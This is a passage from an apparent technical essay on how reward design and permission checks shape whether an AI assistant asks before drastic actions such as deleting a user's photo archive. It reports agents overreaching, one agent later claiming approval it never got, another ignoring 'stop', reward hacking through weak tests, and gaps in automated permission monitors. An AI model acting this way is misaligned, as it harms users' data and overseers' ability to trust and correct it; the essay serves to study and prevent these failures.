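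This is one case, and Cuadros and Maiga are careful about what they conclude from it. The agent had conflicting guidelines, one to ask first about anything it was uncertain of and another to "be resourceful before asking". No rule covered installing software, and nothing enforced the decision to stand down. The agent had also wanted the tool before it saw the thread, so the thread may have had little effect on what followed. The logs contain no comparable incident in about two weeks of earlier operation, but that period is too short to estimate how often such incidents happen. The paper's corresponding author had built the system and took part in the incident, though most of the factual claims rest on logs. When the investigator questioned the agent later, it gave a fluent account of "motivated reasoning", which Cuadros and Maiga rightly treat as a story constructed after the event.

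Despite these limits, the assistant should still ask again when a reply is vague, meaning that the same words would make sense from a user who had not agreed. "Continue", "sounds good" or a thumbs-up is an acceptable answer to "May I delete the photo archive?" if the assistant asked nothing else, but not if it mentioned the archive in the fourth paragraph of a long message. Simmons similarly distinguishes giving consent from merely acting like someone who would give it if asked. The investigator's interest in the tool was at most the latter.

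If the user has already refused an action, the assistant needs even clearer approval before taking it. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that the software keep enforcing a refusal as a rule, since a message can lose its influence as the conversation continues. The user can still change their mind, but only an approval as specific as the refusal should override it.

### A reflexive click

A permission prompt avoids vague replies because it names the action, the user can only allow or deny it, and the assistant waits for the answer. But the user may click "Allow" without reading the prompt.

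Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports the largest test of this so far. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code, its coding agent, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

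Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. If an assistant asked for approval to delete the photo archive, a user paying as little attention as the latter group would say yes about 19 times out of 20.

Fatigue may well explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why 83% of testers approved the command early on. The testers may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command, or not cared. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than an owner would be, but knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often real users catch a dangerous command.

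Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The post explains why the company was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, and a low score for human reviewers supports that decision. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The figures may be right, but independent researchers have not repeated the study.

Other research suggests that people pay uneven attention to permission prompts, even when they have something at stake. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, so the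 true level of care is probably lower. But 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests, which suggests that some of the carelessness is selective.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some paperwork. The agent took 18 actions, 11 of which the assigned tasks required. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond those tasks.

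One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The third group blocked about 40% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group remained statistically significant.

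The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and when the agent asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a human approved 133 and 15 ran automatically.

Yan counts an action as overreach if it goes beyond the assigned task, even when the participant approves it. Under the definition used so far, a real approval would extend the agent's authority, so the action would no longer be overreach. Some of the 133 approvals were surely real. All 31 participants who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and they had no apparent reason to refuse. Other approvals look more doubtful. Before the simulated day began, participants had said which sorts of action they would never allow, but they later approved 24 of the 56 actions of those sorts that they were prompted about. They may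 have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking. The record doesn't show which.

Fatigue doesn't explain Yan's results well. People who had to decide on every action saw 18 prompts and agreed to 40% of the unrequested actions. Those with their own rules saw about 11 prompts and agreed to 67%. Part of the difference could be selection, because a participant who chose "never" got no prompt and had no chance to refuse. But even if everyone who got no prompt would have refused, this group's rate would still be 133 out of 245, or 54%. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data cannot show whether this is right, and the simulation involved no real money or files. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is weak evidence that they think their approvals through.

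Past clicks are even weaker evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A tool that learns from such choices might conclude that the user wants fewer questions about everything. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because repeated approval may come from tiredness or a deadline. So a click counts as a yes to a drastic action only if there is some sign that the user understood that particular request.

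### Writing a request that people read

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan appears once, while the user is thinking about the task, and describes the work in ordinary language. A permission prompt may come after dozens of others that day and usually shows a command.

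If this explanation is right, an assistant should state a drastic action in plain words in the plan, instead of leaving it for a mid-task prompt. The user would then read "Free up space by deleting the photo archive (no backup)" as one of three or four items before anything happens. If a prompt showed only a deletion command and a file path, the user could easily approve it without thinking.

But we can't conclude from the two percentages that people notice dangers in plans. Users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, or because they forgot to mention something. Most commands are harmless, so a 3% rejection rate could be correct. If 39% of plans needed changes and 3% of commands were unwanted, a user who read every word would produce the same figures. To find out whether users scrutinize plans more carefully, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan,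 as Anthropic did with prompts. Users might well miss it if it were the ninth step of twelve.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the wording of requests more directly in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the user knows the file was made from the raw invoices.

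Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. There were four designs, with 20 people assigned to each.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
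| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with so few people per design, that difference could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues estimate it as a reduction of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They did not preregister their analysis. Real users also meet harmful requests far less than half the time, which probably makes them less alert. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The better designs also took about twice as long as the short description, so an assistant can't use them for every temporary file.

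Hossain and colleagues derive their design from four principles: repeat the user's instruction in the user's own words, name the exact action, state its combined consequence, and let the user check each claim. Salerno and colleagues add that a request should show whether the user can undo the action. A request about the archive that follows this advice might read:

"You asked me to 'free up some disk space'. May I permanently delete the folder Photos 2009–2023? I found no backup on this computer, your external drive or iCloud, so you would probably lose these photos for good. I can instead clear temporary files and old installers, which would free less space."

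The user should be able to open the folder from the message and see where the assistant looked for backups. If the folder changes after the user agrees, for example because the camera uploads new pictures to it, the assistant has to ask again.

### A procedure for the photo archive

The rules for silence, vague replies and clicks fit into one procedure, which an assistant can follow before any drastic action.

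1. Check that there was a question. If the assistant did not ask about this action before starting it, no reply can authorize it.
2. Look for an earlier refusal. If there is one, act only on a reply that clearly takes it back.
3. Read the reply as a user who disagreed might have meant it. If it still makes sense, ask again. If there is no reply, wait.
4. Look for a sign that the user took in the request, such as the name of the folder or a comment on the consequence. A bare click is not enough.
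5. Do only what the reply covers, under any conditions it sets, and stop if the user withdraws it.

If the user can easily undo an action, a click is enough to count as a yes. Silence also counts if the user has chosen a setting that treats it as a yes. Yan suggests a short countdown for such actions, with a chance to cancel before the action happens or undo it afterward.

Suppose the assistant has sent the request above. The table applies the procedure to several responses.

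| The user's response | Does it authorize the deletion? | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for three hours | No | It clears the temporary files and leaves the request open. |
| "Great, keep going" | No, since this could refer to the clean-up | It asks whether the user means the photographs too. |
| A click on "Allow", two seconds after the request appears | Not yet | It asks the user to type the folder's name. |
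| "Sure, it's all in iCloud anyway" | No, because the assistant found no copy there | It tells the user so and asks again. |
| "No" | No | It keeps the archive and does not look for another way to get rid of it. |
| "Delete Photos 2009–2023. I have prints of the ones I want" | Yes | It deletes that folder and nothing else. |

A plain "no" can refuse one action or rule out a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and took another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify which kind of refusal they mean. Until the user does, an assistant considering a drastic action should assume the broader one. If the user has said no to deleting the archive, for example, moving it to the trash and emptying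 the trash later would not comply.

Asking the user to type the folder's name might interrupt a reflexive yes, but none of these studies tested it, and people might learn to copy the name as automatically as they click. It would be more tolerable than it sounds if the assistant asked only before drastic actions, since a user would type about three names an hour at the rate assumed earlier. Some users will have meant yes the first time and will find the second question irritating. A user whose disk is nearly full can tolerate that, because the assistant can clear the temporary files while it waits for the answer.

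## Changing the score so that announcing does not pay

An assistant trained on the surprise score has a reason to skip the procedure for the photo archive, because announcing the deletion earns 4.92 points, compared with 1.68 for the harmless clean-up. A developer can change the score in several ways so that the announcement no longer earns more points than the clean-up, but some of these changes also discourage the assistant from asking permission.

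### Charging for messages

The original score penalizes surprising actions but not surprising messages. A developer could penalize both. As calculated earlier, the total penalty for announcing the deletion and carrying it out would then be 9.12 bits, slightly more than the 8.97 bits for deleting the archive without announcing it.

The same result holds for any numbers. Let P(a) be the user's credence, before any message, that the assistant will take action *a*, and let P(m) be their credence that it will send message *m*. By the chain rule of probability:

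P(m and a) = P(m) × P(a given m)

Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the charge for the message plus the charge for the later action equals the surprisal of the two together. The action happens whenever both happen, so P(m and a) can't exceed P(a), and the total charge can't be lower than the charge for acting in silence. The difference is the surprisal of the message given the action, which is 0.15 bits here because the assistant announces 90% of such deletions. If it announced all of them, the difference would be zero, and it can never be negative. The proof covers any number of messages, so a series of hints can't bring the total below the charge for silence either.

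The proof assumes that the user's credences are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability, but real people's credences often don't. A user might give the deletion a credence of 0.2% but, if asked separately, put the chance of an announcement at 5%. If they then believe the announcement as firmly as before, the two charges add up to only 4.40 bits. The announced deletion then scores 0.60, which is still less than the clean-up scores but far more than the −3.97 for a silent deletion. A language model that estimates each credence separately could make the same mistake, so the developer should check that the estimates are consistent with each other.

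The developer also has to group messages by meaning, because the assistant could word the same announcement in a thousand ways. If each wording counted as a different message and all were equally likely, the developer would charge about 10 extra bits for everything the assistant wrote. The proof would still hold, but the charge would mostly reflect the choice of words. Grouping too loosely is worse, because the proof only works if *m* means the same thing in both factors. Suppose the developer charges for "a message about storage", which the user thought 50% likely, but calculates the deletion's surprisal from what the message actually said. The charges are then 1 bit for the message and 0.08 bits for the deletion, and the announced deletion scores 3.92.

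The main drawback of this repair is that it penalizes honest questions. Suppose the user thought it 5% likely that the assistant would ask about the archive. Asking adds 4.32 bits of surprise. If the user agrees, the deletion adds another 0.03 bits, and the assistant scores 0.65 points. It would have scored 1.68 by clearing the temporary files without asking, so it has no reason to ask even when it is certain of a yes. The penalty is also highest for questions the user would never have thought of, including ones about things that seemed too obvious to mention.

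The assistant's past behavior can also weaken the repair, because the penalty depends on how likely the user thought the action was before the first message. If the assistant deleted an archive in half of its earlier clean-ups, the user may give the next deletion a probability of 0.5, and the penalty for a silent deletion is then only 1 bit. To prevent this, the developer needs a baseline expectation that the assistant has not shaped.

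### Measuring surprise from the user's own words

One such baseline uses only what the user has written. The developer gives a separate language model, the reader, all of the user's messages and none of the assistant's. The reader estimates the probability that a typical assistant would delete the archive. Suppose its estimate is 0.002 after "free up some disk space". The reader is not given the announcement, so its estimate stays the same, and the silent and announced deletions both score −3.97. The score does not penalize messages, so the assistant can ask, warn and explain freely.

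However, the reader may not understand the user's reply to a question. Suppose the assistant asks, "May I permanently delete the folder Photos 2009–2023?" and the user writes, "Yes." The reader sees the request for disk space followed by "Yes", but not the assistant's question, so it can't tell what the user has agreed to. The permitted deletion also scores −3.97. A bare "no" is just as unclear without the question.

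Unless the user names the action in the reply, as in "Delete Photos 2009–2023", the reader needs a reliable record of the question. The software can build the question from the exact command that the assistant proposes, show it to the user, and store it with the reply. The assistant should not write this record, because it might describe a vague exchange as approval, as the agent in the Cincinnati lab did. With the software's record, the reader can raise its estimate to 0.98 after a yes, and the permitted deletion scores 4.97.

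But the reader can see from the record what the assistant is considering, which could raise the estimate whatever the user answers. The reader should therefore use the assistant's questions only to interpret the user's replies, and ignore any the user hasn't answered.

The user's own words can cause a similar problem. A user who has just read the announcement might write, "Why are you deleting my photos?" This is a protest, but it also suggests that the deletion is about to happen, so a reader that only predicts the assistant's behavior would rate the deletion as more likely, which would lower the penalty. A reader that checked whether the user had allowed the deletion would not make this mistake, but it would be judging authorization instead of surprise.

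With this baseline, the assistant also gets no credit for correcting a user's mistake. If it explains that a folder is a second copy of a film collection, the surprise score for deleting the folder stays the same until the user replies. That would be absurd for the robot that has to tuck in its arm before it moves, but it is acceptable when the assistant wants to delete files, because it can ask the user.

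### Removing the incentive to change expectations

A more general fix comes from research on causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to its reward. For example, a system that recommends articles can get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. The paper proposes rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing their opinions.

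With the surprise score, the path runs from the announcement through the user's expectation to the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to train an agent as if such a path did not exist. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and they give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. Applied to the photo archive, their method works as follows:

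1. Draw a diagram of how the assistant's messages and actions affect the user's expectation, the free space and the score.
2. Mark the user's expectation as delicate.
3. Choose a default action for comparison, such as clearing the temporary files without sending a message.
4. Estimate what the user would have expected under the default. Here, that is a credence of 0.002 in the deletion.
5. Score what the assistant actually did, but use the estimated expectation in place of the real one.
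6. Train the assistant on that score.

The announced deletion then scores −3.97, the same as a silent one. The announcement may change what the user expects, but this does not improve the assistant's score.

For the fourth step, Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy policy, using a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or holding that state at its current value. They illustrate the last option with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Their agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

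If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short path. Farquhar and colleagues often consider this desirable, because the agent adapts to events without causing them on purpose. But it would be a problem for the photo archive. Suppose the assistant announces the deletion because it habitually describes everything it is about to do. At its next decision, the current expectation already includes the announcement, so the deletion scores 4.92. The developer should therefore fix the expectation at its value before the assistant's first message about the task.

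The method also requires the developer to know which things affect which and to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult when that state is a belief. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't isolate the effect along one path, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. A single announcement is easier to handle because the developer can estimate the user's expectation just before it. In a long task, the user might also learn about the archive from a storage warning or by opening the folder, so the developer would have to estimate what the user would have expected without the assistant's messages.

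Removing an incentive doesn't prevent accidental effects either. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever articles they saw. It reduced the change in users' preferences without noticeably harming recommendation accuracy, but even random recommendations changed those preferences somewhat. They warn that the method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to change it is unlikely to do harm. A user's expectations of an assistant are probably not very stable, because almost anything the assistant writes about its plans can affect them.

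The method scores requests the same way as announcements. If the user agrees to the deletion, their expectation rises because the assistant asked, and the score excludes that increase, so the permitted deletion also scores −3.97. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) showed this problem in a small game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. One player knew a number and the other had to bet on it, and the first player could earn points only by influencing the bet. When the researchers removed that path from training, the first player learned nothing, not even to report the number honestly.

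Sahbane and colleagues had more success with shielding, which checks a new policy for deception and keeps the last safe policy if the new one fails. With shielding, the player learned to report the number honestly. But the game was small enough to check every possible situation, and the method needed a safe policy to start from.

A later paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), removes the incentive by rewarding each step separately, so an early step gets no credit for increasing the reward for a later one. An overseer also rewards steps that seem useful for the future, so the agent can still learn to plan. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could easily pass. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote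 code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Announcing the deletion also makes a later step easier to pass. Under MONA, the announcement would be rewarded only according to the overseer's judgment of it at the time. But if the assistant announced the deletion for another reason, the original score would still reward the deletion. MONA also doesn't help when the whole exploit fits into one step, as it could if the assistant wrote the announcement and ran the command in the same turn.

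The overseer must also avoid judging the announcement by its results. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used simulated outcomes to decide which early steps to approve, the model went back to exploiting the reward. In early 2025 they thought the systems of the time probably did not need MONA, and warned that it could prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

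### Making authorization a separate condition

The repairs so far express the user's objection as a penalty, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If the archive were bigger and deleting it earned 11 points, a silent deletion would score 2.03 even with the user-words baseline, which is more than the clean-up. A surgeon can't make up for missing consent with a good result, and a developer can apply the same principle by checking authorization before calculating the score:

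- If an action is drastic and no authorization covers it, the assistant may not take it, whatever its score.
- If an authorization covers it, or it is not drastic, the assistant can use the surprise score to choose how to proceed.

The surprise score can then still discourage strange ways of doing permitted work, but a low surprisal can't replace a yes.

Anthropic uses a condition of this kind in auto mode, the automated check that replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison reported its launch on 24 March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

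According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, low-risk actions such as reading files go ahead without review, and a separate model checks riskier ones before they run. This model sees the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's prose or the results of its actions. Anthropic removes the prose so that Claude can't get an action approved by, for example, claiming that the user has already agreed. An announcement in prose therefore can't make the check more lenient.

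Whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one real case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete branches it found on a remote server. Anthropic's check is designed to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. "Free up some disk space" is similarly vague about the photo archive. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the check also blocks the agent by default from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

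Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. When the check also read Claude's messages and the results of its actions, it did worse on cases where Claude had gone too far. When it read only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The check therefore needs the user's words, while the assistant's explanations seem to hurt it more than they help. This also supports the user-words baseline, although Anthropic tested a permission check, not a surprise score.

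The check also covers work that one agent passes to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so the first agent could make its own plan look authorized by passing it on. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the software can still identify which parts the user requested.

### How often the check fails

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overreach that employees had refused or someone had later flagged. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and let through 17% of the overreaches. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

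In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The request didn't mention force-pushing. In other cases, the check treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic describes this as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether it covers the action's full effects. Rewording the check's instructions had not produced a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

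The surgeon in *Mohr* made the same mistake when he treated permission for the right ear as permission for the left. An authorization condition therefore has to check both that the user said yes and that the yes covers the action.

According to Anthropic's newer documentation, a user can clear most blocks only with a message that directly and specifically describes the action Claude is about to take. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but a request to clean up a repository does not. Each action normally needs its own approval unless the user has granted standing permission. Some blocks remain whatever the user says.

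This approach requires the user's message to contain the details, so a bare "yes" is not enough. But the check rereads the conversation each time instead of storing the user's refusals as rules. Anthropic warns that a refusal can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, and recommends adding a permanent rule where the user needs a firm guarantee.

Later results are encouraging but hard to compare. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that after improvements, the check's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%, but warned that these rates were not estimates for ordinary work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model did the grading, and users may choose different modes for different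 work, so the check may not explain the whole difference. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

### Four cases under each score

The table compares the original score with the four repairs, using the same invented points as before. It assumes that the user thought a question about the archive was 5% likely, and that the user considers the deletion 98% likely after agreeing to it and 0.1% likely after refusing. For the path-specific objective, the developer holds the user's expectation at its value before the first message.

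| Score | Silent deletion | Announced deletion | Request granted, then deletion | Request refused, then deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original surprise score | −3.97 | +4.92 | +4.97 | −4.97 |
| Charge for messages | −3.97 | −4.12 | +0.65 | −9.29 |
| User-words baseline, bare reply, no record | −3.97 | −3.97 | −3.97 | −3.97 |
| User-words baseline with a record of the question | −3.97 | −3.97 | +4.97 | −4.97 |
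| Path-specific objective | −3.97 | −3.97 | −3.97 | −3.97 |
| Separate authorization condition | Not allowed | Not allowed | +4.97 | Not allowed |

If the assistant sends no messages, the harmless clean-up scores 1.68 in every row, so the announced deletion is not the better choice under any of the repairs. Only two repairs, the user-words baseline with a record and the authorization condition, also make a granted request score higher than the clean-up.

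Under the original score, the assistant can get around a refusal by sending another announcement. If the message is as convincing as before, the user's credence rises from 0.001 to 0.9, and deleting the archive against their wishes scores 4.85. With the user-words baseline and a record, the second announcement changes nothing, although a larger benefit could still outweigh the penalty. The authorization condition rules out the deletion however large the benefit.

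The condition is therefore the best of these repairs for drastic actions, and the user-words baseline is useful for choosing among permitted actions. But the figures in the table are for a condition that catches every overreach. If it missed 17% of them and the developer then applied the original score, an announced deletion that got through would still earn 4.92 points. Using the user-words baseline instead would remove that reward, and a serious penalty for any overreach the developer later discovers would help further.

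### Too many requests

An authorization condition can make an assistant ask too often. A granted request scores about 5 points and a refused one about 2, while clearing the temporary files without asking scores 1.68. The refused request scores slightly more than not asking because the conversation has made the clean-up more predictable. The assistant therefore scores higher by asking, even when it is certain that the user will refuse.

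Subtracting a small penalty for each request would prevent this. With a penalty of 1 point, asking about the archive is worthwhile only if the user is more than about 23% likely to agree. If nine out of ten users would refuse, the assistant clears the temporary files without asking about the archive. Unlike the penalty based on surprisal, this one is no larger for a question the user hadn't thought of. It is safe only alongside the authorization condition, because with the original score it would increase the advantage of announcing over asking.

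The penalty should apply to each drastic action the assistant asks about. If it applied to each message, the assistant could save points by combining twenty actions into one vague question. The penalty also should not be too high, or the assistant would never ask about the forgotten second copy of the film collection, which the user would be glad to delete.

Anthropic avoids many permission requests by having Claude try a safer approach when the check blocks an action and tells it why. The software normally goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is the company's claim about its own product, and fewer interruptions don't show that Claude makes better decisions.

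This convenience comes with more missed overreaches. The check has two stages, a quick filter and a more careful review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaches and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the review reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. For an assistant that takes 300 actions an hour, this would mean about one wrongful block an hour instead of about 25. A developer could still use the filter alone for permanent deletions, which are rare enough that a few extra questions would not bother anyone much.

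### When nobody can answer

If the user is away, the assistant can usually leave its question for when they return. But in the earlier malware example, a strict authorization condition would stop the assistant from disconnecting the computer from the network unless the user had already agreed.

The best solution is to get permission in advance. When setting up the assistant, the user could give it conditional permission, such as "If you think something is attacking my files, disconnect the computer and tell me." Claude Code relies on advance permission when nobody is available to answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, when an unattended run starts in manual mode, the software denies actions that need approval unless the user has set up a way to approve them, such as a rule allowing them.

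Users won't foresee every emergency, so a developer may still want the narrow exception suggested earlier for urgent steps that the user can undo. The developer should record these steps as emergencies, not authorized actions, and review them separately. The surprise penalty should not apply to them, since it would be 6.64 bits if the user had thought the disconnection 1% likely.

The assistant should not earn extra points for declaring an emergency, because training could then teach it to see emergencies where there are none. The exception for emergencies should depend on facts that someone else can check, such as a log showing that a program was encrypting files. If the disk is nearly full and tonight's backup is about to fail for lack of space, deleting the photo archive would not qualify, because the user couldn't undo it and the assistant could pause the backup or clear the temporary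 files instead.

If the exception covers only reversible steps, the assistant will occasionally be unable to prevent harm that only an irreversible step could prevent. A user worried about this can authorize that step in advance. In any emergency, the assistant should tell the user immediately what it has done. The message lets the user reconnect the computer if the assistant was wrong, though it doesn't authorize the disconnection.

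## Testing whether an assistant announces instead of asking

A developer who adopts the authorization condition or the user-words baseline still has to check whether the trained assistant asks before it acts. A customer or regulator may want to check this too, for an assistant whose training they can't inspect. Any of them can test the assistant in two settings, one where the user can reply to its messages with a decision and one where it can only warn the user, and compare how often it takes unwanted actions in each.

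### The four conditions

The tester writes tasks that each have a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that the user would not want. In the disk-space task, the assistant could free enough space by clearing out temporary files and old installers one program at a time, or by deleting the photo archive with a single command. The files and the user are simulated, so the test deletes no real photographs.

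In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an environment of this kind for AuthorizationBench, a standard set of test tasks about overreach. Their software never blocks the forbidden action, because if an agent can't delete a file, the test can't show whether it would have left the file alone. The agent can also always finish the task without overreaching.

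Ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a permitted route that takes extra steps, can lead an agent to overreach even without an attacker. In 87 pairs of similar tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% when the pressure came from planted malicious instructions.

The instruction should not mention the shortcut. If the user forbade deleting photographs, most assistants would probably obey, and the test would reveal little. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three models given written rules about when to ask scored at least 97.3% on average across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask.

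The assistant attempts every task under each of four conditions:

1. The assistant cannot contact the user until it has finished.
2. It can send notices, and it knows that the user can't answer them.
3. It can write to the user, who could answer but never does.
4. It can write to the user, who says no to any message that mentions the shortcut.

In the last two conditions, the assistant must be able to wait. The tester can use a simulated clock, so that three hours pass in a moment, and let the assistant end a run with its request still open. AuthorizationBench limits each run to five minutes and 35 turns. With such a limit, a tester could mistake an assistant that was waiting for one that had failed the task.

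The table compares two hypotheses about what the assistant's messages are for.

| Condition | If messages serve to obtain a decision | If messages serve only to lower surprise |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | Few unwanted actions | Few unwanted actions |
| Notices only | Still few | More |
| Silent user | Still few, because the assistant waits | About as many as with notices only |
| User says no | Still few, because the assistant stops | Many, perhaps after a second announcement |

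An assistant might also overreach for reasons unrelated to its messages, such as misjudging what counts as clutter. It would then take unwanted actions about equally often under all four conditions.

Real results may fall between the two columns. Suppose unwanted actions rise with notices, stay high during silence, and fall sharply after a refusal. This assistant obeys objections but doesn't wait for permission, so its user is safe only while watching the screen. The silent condition is the most informative of the four because the assistant could have left its request open. When it can only send notices, it might honestly think a warning is the best it can offer.

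Even results that matched the right-hand column would not prove that the surprise score caused the behavior. The assistant may have learned from human writing that a polite warning makes many actions acceptable, or its developer may have rewarded it for keeping users informed. To show that the score is the cause, the tester needs a comparison model trained from the same starting point, with the same data and other rewards, but without the surprise penalty. If notices increase unwanted actions equally in both models, something else is the cause. Training results also vary by chance, so the developer should ideally train several models of each kind. Outsiders can rarely train these models, but they can still establish that an assistant announces instead of asking.

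### What to count

The main measure is the share of consequential actions that the assistant announced but the user did not authorize:

announced-but-unauthorized share = consequential actions announced but not authorized ÷ all consequential actions

An action is consequential if its effects are large or hard to reverse, whether or not the user asked for it. The assistant has announced an action if the user could see a message about it before it began. Such messages include questions whose answers the assistant didn't wait for.

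This share can mislead on its own. It is zero when the assistant can't send messages, no matter how many archives it deletes. It also falls if the assistant takes more authorized actions, even though the user loses just as many photographs. The tester should therefore also report the number of unauthorized actions the assistant took, including those it didn't announce.

An assistant that did nothing would have a perfect record on all of these counts, so the tester should also report how many tasks the assistant finished by the permitted route. Yan and Hossain and colleagues likewise reported, in their studies of human approval, both how much legitimate work went ahead and how much overreach got through.

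Three secondary measures show how much use an announcement was to the user:

- The time between the message and the start of the action, which the surprise score ignores.
- The prominence of the message, for example whether it stood alone, sat in the fourth paragraph of a progress report, or appeared only in a log.
- Whether the user could still have stopped the action after reading the message.

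The tester can check the last of these in some extra runs by sending "Stop" half a minute after the announcement and seeing what survives. The wording of the announcement is poor evidence here. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### Labeling authorization

Two raters should decide independently whether the user authorized each consequential action. They need the user's instruction and replies, the exact question each reply answered, and a software log of the assistant's actions. They should not see the assistant's explanations, because the assistant may claim an approval the user never gave, as in the Cincinnati incident. Different raters, who don't know the first pair's verdicts, can then label each of the assistant's messages as an announcement or a request.

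The test record can follow the approval system that Hossain and colleagues designed, which logs the agent's actual commands and their effects without relying on the agent's description of them. The system also separates "violation" from "unknown", so missing evidence does not count as compliance. Raters should have an "unclear" label for the same reason.

The assistant's own statements can still be used as evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues let their automated judge treat an agent's statement that it had included certain data as a strong admission. Such an admission is more credible than a claim of permission, because an agent has little reason to confess falsely to overreach but has a reason to claim permission it never had.

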